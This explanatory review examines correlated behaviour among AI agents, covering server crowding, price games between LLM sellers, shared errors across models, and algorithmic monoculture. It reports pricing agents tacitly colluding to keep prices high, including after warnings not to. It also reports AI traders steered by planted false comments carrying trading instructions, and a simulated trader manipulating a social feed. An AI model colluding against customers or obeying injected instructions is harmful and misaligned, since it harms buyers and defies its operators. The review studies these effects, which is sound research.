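The least stable group consisted entirely of strong agents, and the group of weak agents was about as stable as the best mixture. If a spread of capability were dangerous in this game, the mixed groups should have been the least stable. The weak agents' choices were almost uncorrelated, while the choices of any two strong agents in a mixed group had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25. Correlation matters because the majority loses, and six agents that act alike in a group of eleven are the majority whichever side they choose.

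A simple model predicts the share of strong agents at which their advantage should disappear. Chong and colleagues estimated that weak agents lean towards one side by 0.078 votes per agent, and strong agents lean towards the other by 0.474. These leans cancel out when strong agents make up 0.078/(0.078 + 0.474) = 14% of the group, or between one and two agents out of eleven. The advantage actually disappeared at about 13%, but there was so little data that the prediction could have been anywhere from 7% to 25%.

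Chong and colleagues call the experiment a pilot. They ran each mix one to three times and counted 50 rounds per run. A lone strong agent's advantage (0.11) is smaller than its standard error (0.13). The strong agents were all copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether they lost because they were strong or because they were copies. Testing a mix of different strong models would help answer that.

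### Nine jobs and two servers

The cleanest test keeps the agents' average behaviour almost constant and changes only whether they act together. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) came close to this with recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

In the experiment, each agent had a job to complete before a deadline and could send it to server A or server B. Server A had failed and then recovered, but an outdated status report still listed it as unavailable. The agents also saw a correct record showing that server A had just completed a job. In the main test, nine agents had one round left. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two, so the group could finish at most eight.

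With four of the five models, nearly every agent went to server A. The groups completed about six jobs and left server B idle. Agents running on the fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent two-thirds of their requests to server B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88 jobs on average. Even with identical instructions, a group could have averaged 7.40 jobs if each agent had picked server A with a probability of 74%.

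The shared evidence raised the average for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol from 2.12 jobs to 6, so it wasn't harmful in general. But every agent received the same evidence, and each made a reasonable choice that worked badly when all nine made it.

The experimenters then added a random number to each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. Overall, each number appeared equally often in both kinds of group.

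| Model | Jobs completed, same number | Jobs completed, different numbers | Requests to server A, same number | Requests to server A, different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.12 | 7.25 | 74% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.50 | 7.25 | 66% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 100% | 100% |

Sol and Gemini groups completed about two more jobs when their members had different numbers, although the share of requests going to each server hardly changed. When all nine Sol agents had the same number, they tended to switch servers together. Seventeen of the 24 groups sent everything to server A. The other seven sent most of their requests to server B, which could complete only two jobs.

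This is strong evidence that correlation can cause harm while average behaviour stays the same. It is weaker evidence about lasting differences in speed, caution or capability, because the agents in each group ran on the same model. Different inputs don't always lead to different actions. Haiku agents chose server A whatever number they had, and telling them that nine agents were competing didn't change this. An explicit rule assigning each agent to a server by its number raised their average to 7.46.

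Crowding onto one server is harmless if that server can handle the work. When Ezaki and colleagues left only six jobs to complete, or gave the agents another round, the Haiku agents all still chose server A and lost nothing.

Similar agents can also all miss an opportunity. In another test, server A had recovered but no agent had tried it since. When agents running on Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna were not told that a failed server could recover, they tried server A in none of their 1,152 decisions. One unusually bold agent could have discovered the recovery for the whole group, although this is also the kind of agent that causes harm in the unilateralist's curse.

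### Two sellers who could undercut each other

Sellers face the opposite problem from agents sharing a server, because they earn more if they all keep prices high. Their customers benefit if they don't. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which differences between pricing agents stop them from keeping prices high.

Two agents sold the same product, which cost them $1 a unit, for up to 1,000 rounds. They could not message each other. Most agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Two sellers who each maximise their profit for the current round would charge $1.47, and a monopolist would charge about $1.92.

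The experiment's demand formula can be used to calculate what a seller gains by undercutting. If there are 100 potential customers and both sellers charge $1.80, each earns about $32.70 a round. A seller who drops to $1.61 while the other stays at $1.80 earns $36.40. If the other seller then charges $1.47 in every later round, the first seller's best response is to charge $1.47 too, and each earns $22.20. Undercutting therefore gains the first seller $3.70 once and loses it $10.50 in every later round.

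Whether undercutting pays depends on the seller's patience. If δ is the value today of a dollar earned next round, the later losses are worth $10.50 × δ/(1 − δ) today. Undercutting pays only if this is less than $3.70, so δ must be below about 0.26. Keppo and colleagues gave patient agents a δ of 0.95, which makes the later losses worth about $200. They gave impatient agents a δ of zero, so later losses didn't count.

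No amount of patience will keep a seller's price high if the other seller never notices undercutting. If the other seller notices only one time in ten, the expected loss per round falls to $1.05, and a seller needs a δ of at least 0.78 to keep its price high.

The average prices over ten runs of each pairing were:

| Pair of agents | Price | Above the competitive price of $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
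| Both impatient | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but only one sees the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and a fixed Q-learning program | $1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that kept learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Larger and smaller language model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% |

Q-learning is a simpler method that works by trial and error. The program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and usually picks the best one for the current situation.

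### Which differences weakened collusion

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience disrupt collusion. But replacing a patient agent with an impatient one also lowers the pair's average patience. If only average patience mattered, we would expect the mixed pair's result to be near the midpoint between the results for two patient agents and two impatient ones. That midpoint is 11%, and the mixed pair's result was 10%.

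The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per pairing. Two patient agents charged 57% above the competitive price, two impatient ones 29% below it, and a mixed pair 36% above it. The midpoint is 14%, so the mixed pair colluded more than average patience would suggest. (The impatient pair charged only about 5 cents more than the product cost them, which is too low even for a seller that cares only about the current round, so this midpoint is a rough guide.)

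A better test would compare the mixed pair with two agents that each have a δ of 0.475, halfway between the extremes. By the calculation above, both would be patient enough to keep the price at $1.80. If they did, the lower price in the mixed pair would have to come from the difference in patience, which puts one agent below the threshold.

The results on data access have a similar gap, because Keppo and colleagues didn't test a pair in which neither agent could see the other's past prices. When only one could, the agent that couldn't stayed near $1.60 in a typical run, and the other undercut it at $1.55. According to the theory, this happened because one agent couldn't detect undercutting, and collusion would be no greater if neither could. A regulator who wants lower prices might do better to restrict both sellers' access to each other's prices than to make access unequal.

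The strongest evidence that a difference between agents itself weakens collusion comes from pairing a language model with a Q-learning program. Two patient language models colluded, and Calvano and colleagues had found in 2020 that two Q-learning programs can also learn to collude. The mixed pairs never settled on a stable price. The language model held its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning program kept changing its own, and the language model eventually cut its price to compete.

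There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, the figures of 2% and 8% use the lower of the two sellers' final prices, whereas the other rows use averages. Second, each Q-learning program had trained against another Q-learning program before it was paired with the language model. It may have failed to collude because it had not trained with the language model, in which case two Q-learning programs that had not trained with each other might also fail.

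A difference in capability seems to have slowed collusion without weakening it. When a large model was paired with a smaller one of 14 billion parameters, the pair took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195, but ended up at nearly the same price as two large models. Both agents were patient and could see each other's prices, so neither had a stronger reason to undercut than in a uniform pair. In a typical run, the larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one tried different prices and then followed.

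Evidence from real markets also suggests that the mix of agents matters. Assad and colleagues found that German petrol stations' profit margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted pricing software. A single station without the software was apparently enough to prevent the increase.

### Larger groups of similar sellers

Anthropic put three to eight similar agents in a pricing game in which all paid the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Matching alone doesn't prove collusion, because sellers of identical products also match prices when they compete hard. Anthropic describes the result as collusion but doesn't report how far prices were above cost. It also didn't run a mixed group for comparison,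 so the experiment doesn't show whether different agents would have behaved otherwise.

Larger groups of agents may struggle less to collude than Keppo and colleagues' results suggest. Three patient agents charged 36% above $1.47, four charged 11% above it and five only 3%, but $1.47 is the competitive price for two sellers. With five sellers in the same market it would be about $1.31, so the five agents were still charging about 15% too much. However, they never settled on a common price, unlike Anthropic's agents, which had a public list.

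Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. In Keppo and colleagues' tests with GPT-5-mini, a simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered two patient agents' prices from $2.31 to $1.04. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also found that sellers drifted into collusion without a private channel, but that warnings often failed to stop them. Agents can still profit from high prices after being told not to collude, so the instruction works only as long as they obey it.

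### Agreements worth keeping

In both settings, differences between agents could benefit the people who depended on them. Different numbers spread jobs over two servers, and some differences between sellers lowered prices. But customers want sellers to undercut one another, while users of a shared server want the agents to follow any limit that keeps it running.

Suppose agents from several companies each agree to limit their requests so that a shared server stays fast. Like the sellers, each agent can gain now by exceeding its limit but loses later if the others respond by abandoning theirs. An impatient agent would break the agreement for the same reason it undercuts a rival. A patient agent would also break it if the others couldn't see how many requests it sent. A mix of patient and impatient agents that lowers prices in a market could therefore overload the server.

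Making the agents alike wouldn't necessarily preserve the agreement. Anthropic also had similar agents that could talk to one another play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do worse if everyone does it. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward.

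## How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

Many of the groups in these experiments were copies of one model. Companies can use models from several developers, which might make their agents' mistakes more independent. That depends on how often different models make the same mistakes, which researchers have measured mainly with exam-style questions.

### Counting shared mistakes

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions with four options, and each gets 30 wrong:

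| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 60 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 20 |

If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 30% of 30%, or 9 questions. In fact both are wrong on 20, so the error correlation is

ρ = (0.20 − 0.09)/(0.30 − 0.09) ≈ 0.52

The numerator is how far joint errors exceed the level expected by chance. The denominator is the largest possible excess, which would occur if both models failed on exactly the same 30 questions.

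This correlation doesn't measure whether the models chose the same wrong option. If they did so on 12 of the 20 questions, they would agree 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for two models picking at random among the three wrong options. Such agreement matters wherever agents' errors add up, as in a market, because errors in opposite directions would cancel out.

### Similar errors from different developers

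*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly using their recorded answers on two public leaderboards. On the Helm leaderboard, where questions have four options, when two models were both wrong they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

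Having the same developer raised two models' agreement by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face but only 2.2 on Helm. Having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only place Kim and colleagues could check this. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. They estimated that two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the Helm questions they both got wrong. The estimate rose to 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate.

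Brand names can also be a poor guide to whether two models make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, which makes it hard to compare similarity across levels of accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

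κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Models A and B agree on 72 of 100 questions. They are both right on 60 and give the same wrong answer on 12. Independent models with the same accuracy would agree on about 52 (49 right and 3 wrong), so κ is (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.42. A κ of 0 would mean the models agree no more than expected from their accuracy, and 1 would mean their answers are identical. The full version uses the probability each model gives each option, so two models that split 49–51 and 51–49 between the same two options count as nearly alike.

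Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar errors, and Ross and colleagues found the same pattern in their trading experiment.

These models are well out of date, but newer ones show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) asked models to judge which of two replies was better. Five small open models were right 66% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.20. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

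For the strongest models, choosing different developers barely changed the correlation between their errors. In the same test, the average correlation was 0.42 for leading models from different developers and 0.40 for three versions of Google's Gemini. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine developers. On questions from a mix of subjects, the correlation was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

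Differences in capability had a larger effect. When Hossain and colleagues paired a leading model with a small open one, the correlation between their errors was only 0.07. Different error rates explain part of this, because a model that errs 11% of the time and one that errs 34% of the time can't have an error correlation above 0.49, but 0.07 is far below that limit. Mixing agents of different capability can therefore make their errors more independent, but it means including some that err more often.

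### Mistakes in the answer key

Some of the mistakes that strong models appear to share may be correct answers marked wrong because the answer key has errors.

Suppose 5% of the labels in a test like Hossain and colleagues' are wrong, and two models each make real mistakes on 3.3% of the questions, independently of each other. Both will appear to be 92% accurate, and their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.56, solely because of the wrong labels. These figures match those for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

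This doesn't show that the real answer key is that unreliable. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change, but they tested only the less accurate models. At 63% accuracy, a key with 5% errors would create a correlation of only about 0.02, so their result is weak evidence about the more accurate models.

A second set of questions gives better evidence that the strong models really do make similar errors. The same three models were only 71% accurate on it, and the correlation between their errors was 0.60. Errors in the answer key could produce that correlation on their own only if they affected nearly a quarter of the questions. That seems too many to be simple labelling mistakes, but the labels record which replies people preferred, and the three models could share a bias towards different replies.

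Faulty answer keys would also make errors look more alike as models improve, because they account for a growing share of the apparent errors. This probably explains little of the trend that Goel and colleagues found, since even Llama 3.1 70B, one of their larger models, got about half the questions wrong on one of their tests. It is a more serious concern for current models. Chen found that all 67 models in a larger comparison, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted about seven such shared failures. The extra failures could come from weaknesses that all the models share, but a faulty key or grading program would produce the same pattern.

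### Forecasts of real events

Forecasts avoid this problem because they can be checked against what happened. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The outcomes were already known. Each forecast's error was its probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and 0.78 after removing the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

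Spiro concludes that the three models behave almost like a single model. The correlation between their errors alone can't show this, because the errors are measured against the same outcomes. Suppose two forecasters each pick a random number between 30% and 70% for every event, and half the events happen. Both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.95 even though the forecasts are unrelated. A fairer test would compare the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't.

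Spiro contrasts the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from earlier research and may not measure error in the same way. A more informative comparison is the average squared error, which was 0.084 for the combined forecast of Metaculus users and 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. This gap means that much of the models' error was avoidable. Metaculus users could follow the news, but the models saw only the question and some background. The models may have made similar errors largely because they all lacked information that agents with web search would have.

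All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would not remove this bias.

### When some questions are hard

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two models can fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Whether that counts as similarity depends on what the researcher means by "independent".

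Differences in question difficulty alone could produce the error correlation of 0.52 between models A and B. Suppose both models always get 55 easy questions out of the 100 right, and each independently gets two-thirds of the other 45 wrong. Each model then gets 30 questions wrong, and 45 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 20 of those are the same for both. These counts match the table, so they give the same correlation.

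Difficulty can also explain why models choose the same wrong answer. If each hard question has one tempting wrong option that attracts 75% of the errors, and the other two attract 12.5% each, two models will choose the same wrong answer on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² ≈ 59% of the questions they both get wrong. That is close to the 60% in the example, which is also the figure Kim and colleagues found on Helm.

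Models may give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question because they favour the same answer letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern came mostly from one small model, Llama 3.2 1B.

When Jo and colleagues let the difficulty of each answer option vary, the correlations between models on Helm shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers. If every model in the data has the same weakness on tides, the method will rate questions about tides as hard, and the shared errors won't show up as correlation.

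When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between the models' errors nearly vanished. The correlations returned as they added models from other companies, some of which could answer questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of question difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared errors. The Helm data therefore fit two opposite conclusions, that the models are largely independent or that they are too alike for the data to reveal their similarity.

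Engineers met the same problem decades ago. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Eckhardt and Lee had already explained that this happens because some inputs are hard for everyone. Joint failures make it less reliable to check one program with another, whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Replacing one model with another helps if they have different blind spots, but much less if the cases are hard for every model.

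### Similarities that difficulty doesn't explain

One way to address the objection is to measure difficulty without using the models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, each answered by 100 people. Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct and used the amount of disagreement to measure difficulty. The errors of nine models from seven developers had an average correlation of 0.39. This fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, which keeps the effect of difficulty but removes any other link between models.

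The results for these nine models are the strongest evidence that question difficulty alone doesn't explain why models make the same mistakes. Together, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models, or about 2.7 on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the result, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

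However, questions that divide people aren't necessarily hard for models. Kohli also estimated that ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, but the comparison favours people because the majority's answer is treated as correct, so most people can never be wrong on the same question.

Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, using the small open models' errors to measure it. On their main test, the average correlation between leading models rose only from 0.465 to 0.467. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the leading models' errors were only slightly related to the small models' errors, so the small models are a poor guide to what the leading ones find hard.

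Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models on ten sets of test questions in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. They also compared the pair's replies to unrelated, open-ended prompts by compressing them together. If two replies compressed together take up little more space than one, they share patterns of wording and structure.

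Pairs whose replies differed more in this way shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets, even after allowing for the models' capability and how similar their replies were in meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22, but it suggests that hard questions aren't the only reason models share errors. If they were, the way two models write about unrelated subjects shouldn't predict their shared mistakes.

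Jo and colleagues also found two clusters of similar models on Hugging Face that neither overall accuracy nor specialisation by subject could explain. The clusters seemed to reflect who had built the models and what they had built them from. The finding that errors become more alike as capability rises is less certain, because Goel and colleagues' measure corrects for accuracy but not for tempting wrong answers. However, they found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main reason for the trend.

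### Possible causes

Spiro suggests that models make similar mistakes because they share a basic design and learn from much of the same internet text, and because developers train them in similar ways to suit people's preferences. The forecasting study tested none of these explanations.

Shared training data is a plausible cause of shared mistakes, but this is hard to test on finished models because outsiders rarely know exactly what text went into them. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. Gaps in the text they all learned from could explain this, but so could the difficulty of the questions. Ghanem suggests planting harmless markers in public sources and checking which models pick them up. That would reveal overlapping data, but not whether the overlap causes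 shared errors. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on separate collections of text and compare their mistakes.

Hossain and colleagues tested preference training more directly by training three small models to judge replies better, using GRPO, a method that rewards good answers. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The training ran for only 100 steps on about 200 pairs of replies, so full-scale training might have a different effect.

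Two other studies followed models through successive stages of training, but they measured how similar the models' writing was, not whether they shared errors. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that models' replies were already strikingly similar after developers had trained them on example answers, before any preference training. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that replies from two model families kept growing closer in meaning during preference training. Preference training may therefore add to a similarity that begins earlier.

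Capable models may also come to represent the world in similar ways internally, whatever their training. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true, in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Across 15 open models, the classifiers' errors had an average correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the models' written answers, so the similarity doesn't seem to arise only when a model puts its answer into words. But the classifiers all learned from labelled examples, which may have given them some errors in common.

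Changing the design may not be enough to make errors more diverse either. Goel and colleagues concluded this after looking at models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use.

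## When is failing together worse than failing separately?

If AI models make many of the same mistakes, the agents running on them will often fail at the same time. That is worse than failing at different times only if harm grows faster than the number of agents that fail at once.

Suppose a hundred agents each fail on 1% of days. On average there is one failure a day, whether the agents fail independently or are identical and all fail on the same days. If each failure costs $1,000 regardless of what the other agents do, the long-run cost is also the same in both cases.

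Now suppose harm grows with the square of the number of failures in a day, so two failures on the same day do four times as much damage as one. Expected harm is then the variance of the number of failures plus the square of its mean. For independent agents, the variance is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99 and the mean is 1, so expected harm is about 2 units a day. Identical agents all fail together on one day in 100, doing 100² = 10,000 units of harm, which averages 100 a day. Even an error correlation of 0.1 raises expected harm to about 12 a day.

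Other assumptions about harm give very different results:

| Harm on a given day | Expected harm, independent agents | Expected harm, identical agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit per failure | 1 | 1 |
| The square of the number of failures | 2 | 100 |
| 1 unit if any agent fails, however many do | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 1 unit if more than ten agents fail | 0.000000006 | 0.01 |

Identical agents are much safer than independent ones when the first failure does most of the damage, as with the published security flaw. But if a support team can repair ten agents a day, identical agents will overwhelm it on one day in a hundred, while independent agents almost never will.

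Companies often choose the same model because it is better than the alternatives, so a fairer comparison would let the identical agents fail less often. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, any improvement makes sharing a model worthwhile. If harm grows with the square of that number, sharing is worthwhile only if the identical agents fail on fewer than 0.02% of days, which is one-fiftieth of the independent agents' failure rate.

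Sharing a model can also make failures more frequent, because it attracts attackers. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, point out that an attacker's gains can grow with the number of agents an attack works on while its cost stays the same. An attack that costs $50,000 to develop and brings in $1,000 per agent would lose money against one company's agent but make a $50,000 profit against a hundred copies. However, the developer of a shared model can fix a flaw for every user at once.

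### Seven models trading one asset

Ross and colleagues measured how much AI traders err together by looking at the residual, the part of each order that isn't a response to the gap between the price and the asset's true value.

They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios with different price gaps, recent trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then fitted a straight line relating each model's orders to the price gap and treated what the line didn't explain as the residual. They calculated the correlation between the residuals for each of the 21 pairs of models.

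The residual of a single model had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over more models would reduce this to no less than 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models. Averaging any number of these models would therefore reduce the variance no more than averaging about two independent ones. More capable pairs were more correlated, and a pair's average capability explained 47 to 58% of the variation in correlation, depending on the measure of capability. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference.

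The link with capability is less certain than these figures suggest. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations, and one unusual model could create much of the trend. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, scored far below the others on one of the two capability measures. If it traded erratically, all six of its pairs would combine low capability with low correlation. Ross and colleagues list eight models but report testing seven, and it isn't clear which one they left out. GPT-5.4-nano's relative capability is also unclear, since it ranks third of the eight on one measure and seventh on the other.

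A higher correlation also doesn't necessarily mean a riskier market. Suppose all models react to the news in the same way, which contributes a variance of 0.010, and each adds its own random noise. If the noise of weak models has a variance of 0.030, the correlation between two of them is 0.010/0.040 = 0.25. If the noise of strong models has a variance of 0.003, their correlation is 0.010/0.013 = 0.77. The strong models are much more correlated, but the floor is 0.010 in both cases, and ten strong models have a lower combined variance than ten weak ones.

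Ross and colleagues recognise that better reasoning could reduce the variance of the residuals while raising their correlation. The floor rises only if the second effect is larger, and they don't report whether it is. The residual also includes sensible reactions to a trend or an analyst's opinion, so some of it may not be error.

### False news in a simulated market

Ross and colleagues then put AI traders into a simulated market for a single asset, alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at $100, rose to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. All the AI traders in each market ran on the same model.

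The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When only AI traders remained, the average gap was about $1.30 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.70 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents with nearly identical behaviour improved the market because they agreed on the right answer.

Next, every trader saw eight comments each round, all falsely claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30% too high. This time, the price moved further from the true value as the share of AI traders grew. With only AI traders, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Every AI order had pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were harmless and mixed, but with the false comments, only 68% of orders did so with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% with Haiku and 42% with Sonnet.

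The comments contained instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so the wrong price is not surprising. An agent that fully obeyed them would value a $120 asset at $92 to $96. The experiment therefore measures how easily false instructions mislead agents at least as much as it measures the danger of correlation.

The number of agents also made no difference by itself, because the price in this simulation responds to the average order. One misled trader alone in the market would distort the price as much as a hundred would. To isolate the effect of correlation, the researchers could have told half the agents that the estimate was too high and the other half that it was too low. Each agent would have been just as misinformed, but many of their errors would have cancelled out.

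They ran each setting only three times with the comments and five times without. They also never mixed models within a market, so the results don't show whether a mixture would have resisted the false news better. *Machine Spirits* (2026) suggests that AI traders may have looked stabilising in earlier experiments because those experiments contained too little variety. Different kinds of agent could adapt to one another in ways that make prices less stable.

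Still, real traders read the same news, and somebody may have a reason to falsify it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes a simulated trader that controlled posts on a social feed. This trader learned to mislead another trader that followed the feed's sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

Evidence on whether AI traders copy others is mixed. According to the survey, experiments at the Federal Reserve found that AI agents followed the crowd less than people did, while another study found that models copied analysts' ratings when shown them. But agents can make the same trade without copying one another. If they run on similar models and read the same false report, they can all sell even if they can't see one another's trades.

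### Similar agents outside markets

Anthropic observed the same tendency in other tasks. When it asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

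Unlike duplicate titles, duplicate strategies can do harm. In the job-queue experiment, one run used more than 20,000 requests for each accepted job. Constant polling might help a single agent get ahead, but when all the agents do it, none of them gets ahead and the queue fills up.

The agents that betrayed one another simultaneously in a repeated prisoner's dilemma show why timing can matter. Suppose two players earn 3 points each when both cooperate and 1 each when both betray. If only one betrays, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If each player betrays in half the rounds, their combined score averages 4 points a round when they betray in the same rounds and 5 when they take turns.

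This also depends on how the losses add up. Compared with full cooperation, the pair loses 1 point if one player betrays and 4 if both do. If a lone betrayer earned only 4 points, those losses would be 2 and 4, and it wouldn't matter whether the betrayals happened together. Anthropic doesn't give the payoffs it used and didn't run a varied group for comparison, so we can't tell from its experiments how much of the lost reward came from acting together.

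Copies of the same model can divide up work instead of all doing the same thing, if they have a way to coordinate. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions and a shared forum, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents specialised in different kinds of flaw and found 266 flaws. Agents working separately on assigned sections of code found 21, with about a quarter of the computation. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The forum didn't clearly make the search more efficient, since the two methods used about the same amount of computation per flaw in the code they both covered.

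### When a better algorithm leads to worse decisions

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even if it never fails badly. In a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or a slightly more accurate algorithm available to both firms. The evaluators' errors are independent, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

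Suppose there are three candidates, worth $20,000, $10,000 and nothing to either firm. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let that factor be 2 for the evaluators and 2.15 for the algorithm. An evaluator then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59% of the time. A firm can expect to gain:

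| This firm's choice | If the other firm uses its own evaluator | If the other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | $12,415 | $12,305 |
| The algorithm | $12,721 | $12,330 |

A firm is better off with the algorithm whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gains $85 less than if both had kept their own evaluators.

The firm that chooses second is worse off. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets whoever is second on the list. If it uses its own evaluator, it assesses the remaining candidates independently and may find a good one that the first firm missed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver.

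The losses in these examples are small. In one, the total is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm than when both use evaluators. In another, with three firms, the average gain per firm falls from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, sharing it benefits everyone. Under some assumptions about ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and a firm can even do better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one.

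*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) puts a limit on the damage. When firms choose freely among sources of advice and none can gain by switching, together they achieve at least half the best possible total value, however many firms there are. This assumes that no candidate has negative value and that every source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A source with a systematic bias can break the second assumption, and the guarantee weakens as the bias grows.

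### Does sharing an algorithm shut people out?

Critics also worry that a person the shared algorithm ranks low won't get a job anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will have no job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A candidate the first firm rejects can still be the best one left when a later firm chooses.

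Different people may miss out, though. A single algorithm can exclude a whole group if it is so biased that it ranks every member at the bottom. Having many algorithms makes that less likely but can exclude people in other ways. For example, a candidate whom all 90 algorithms rank second can end up without a job if each algorithm has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that neither arrangement is clearly more likely to exclude a particular group.

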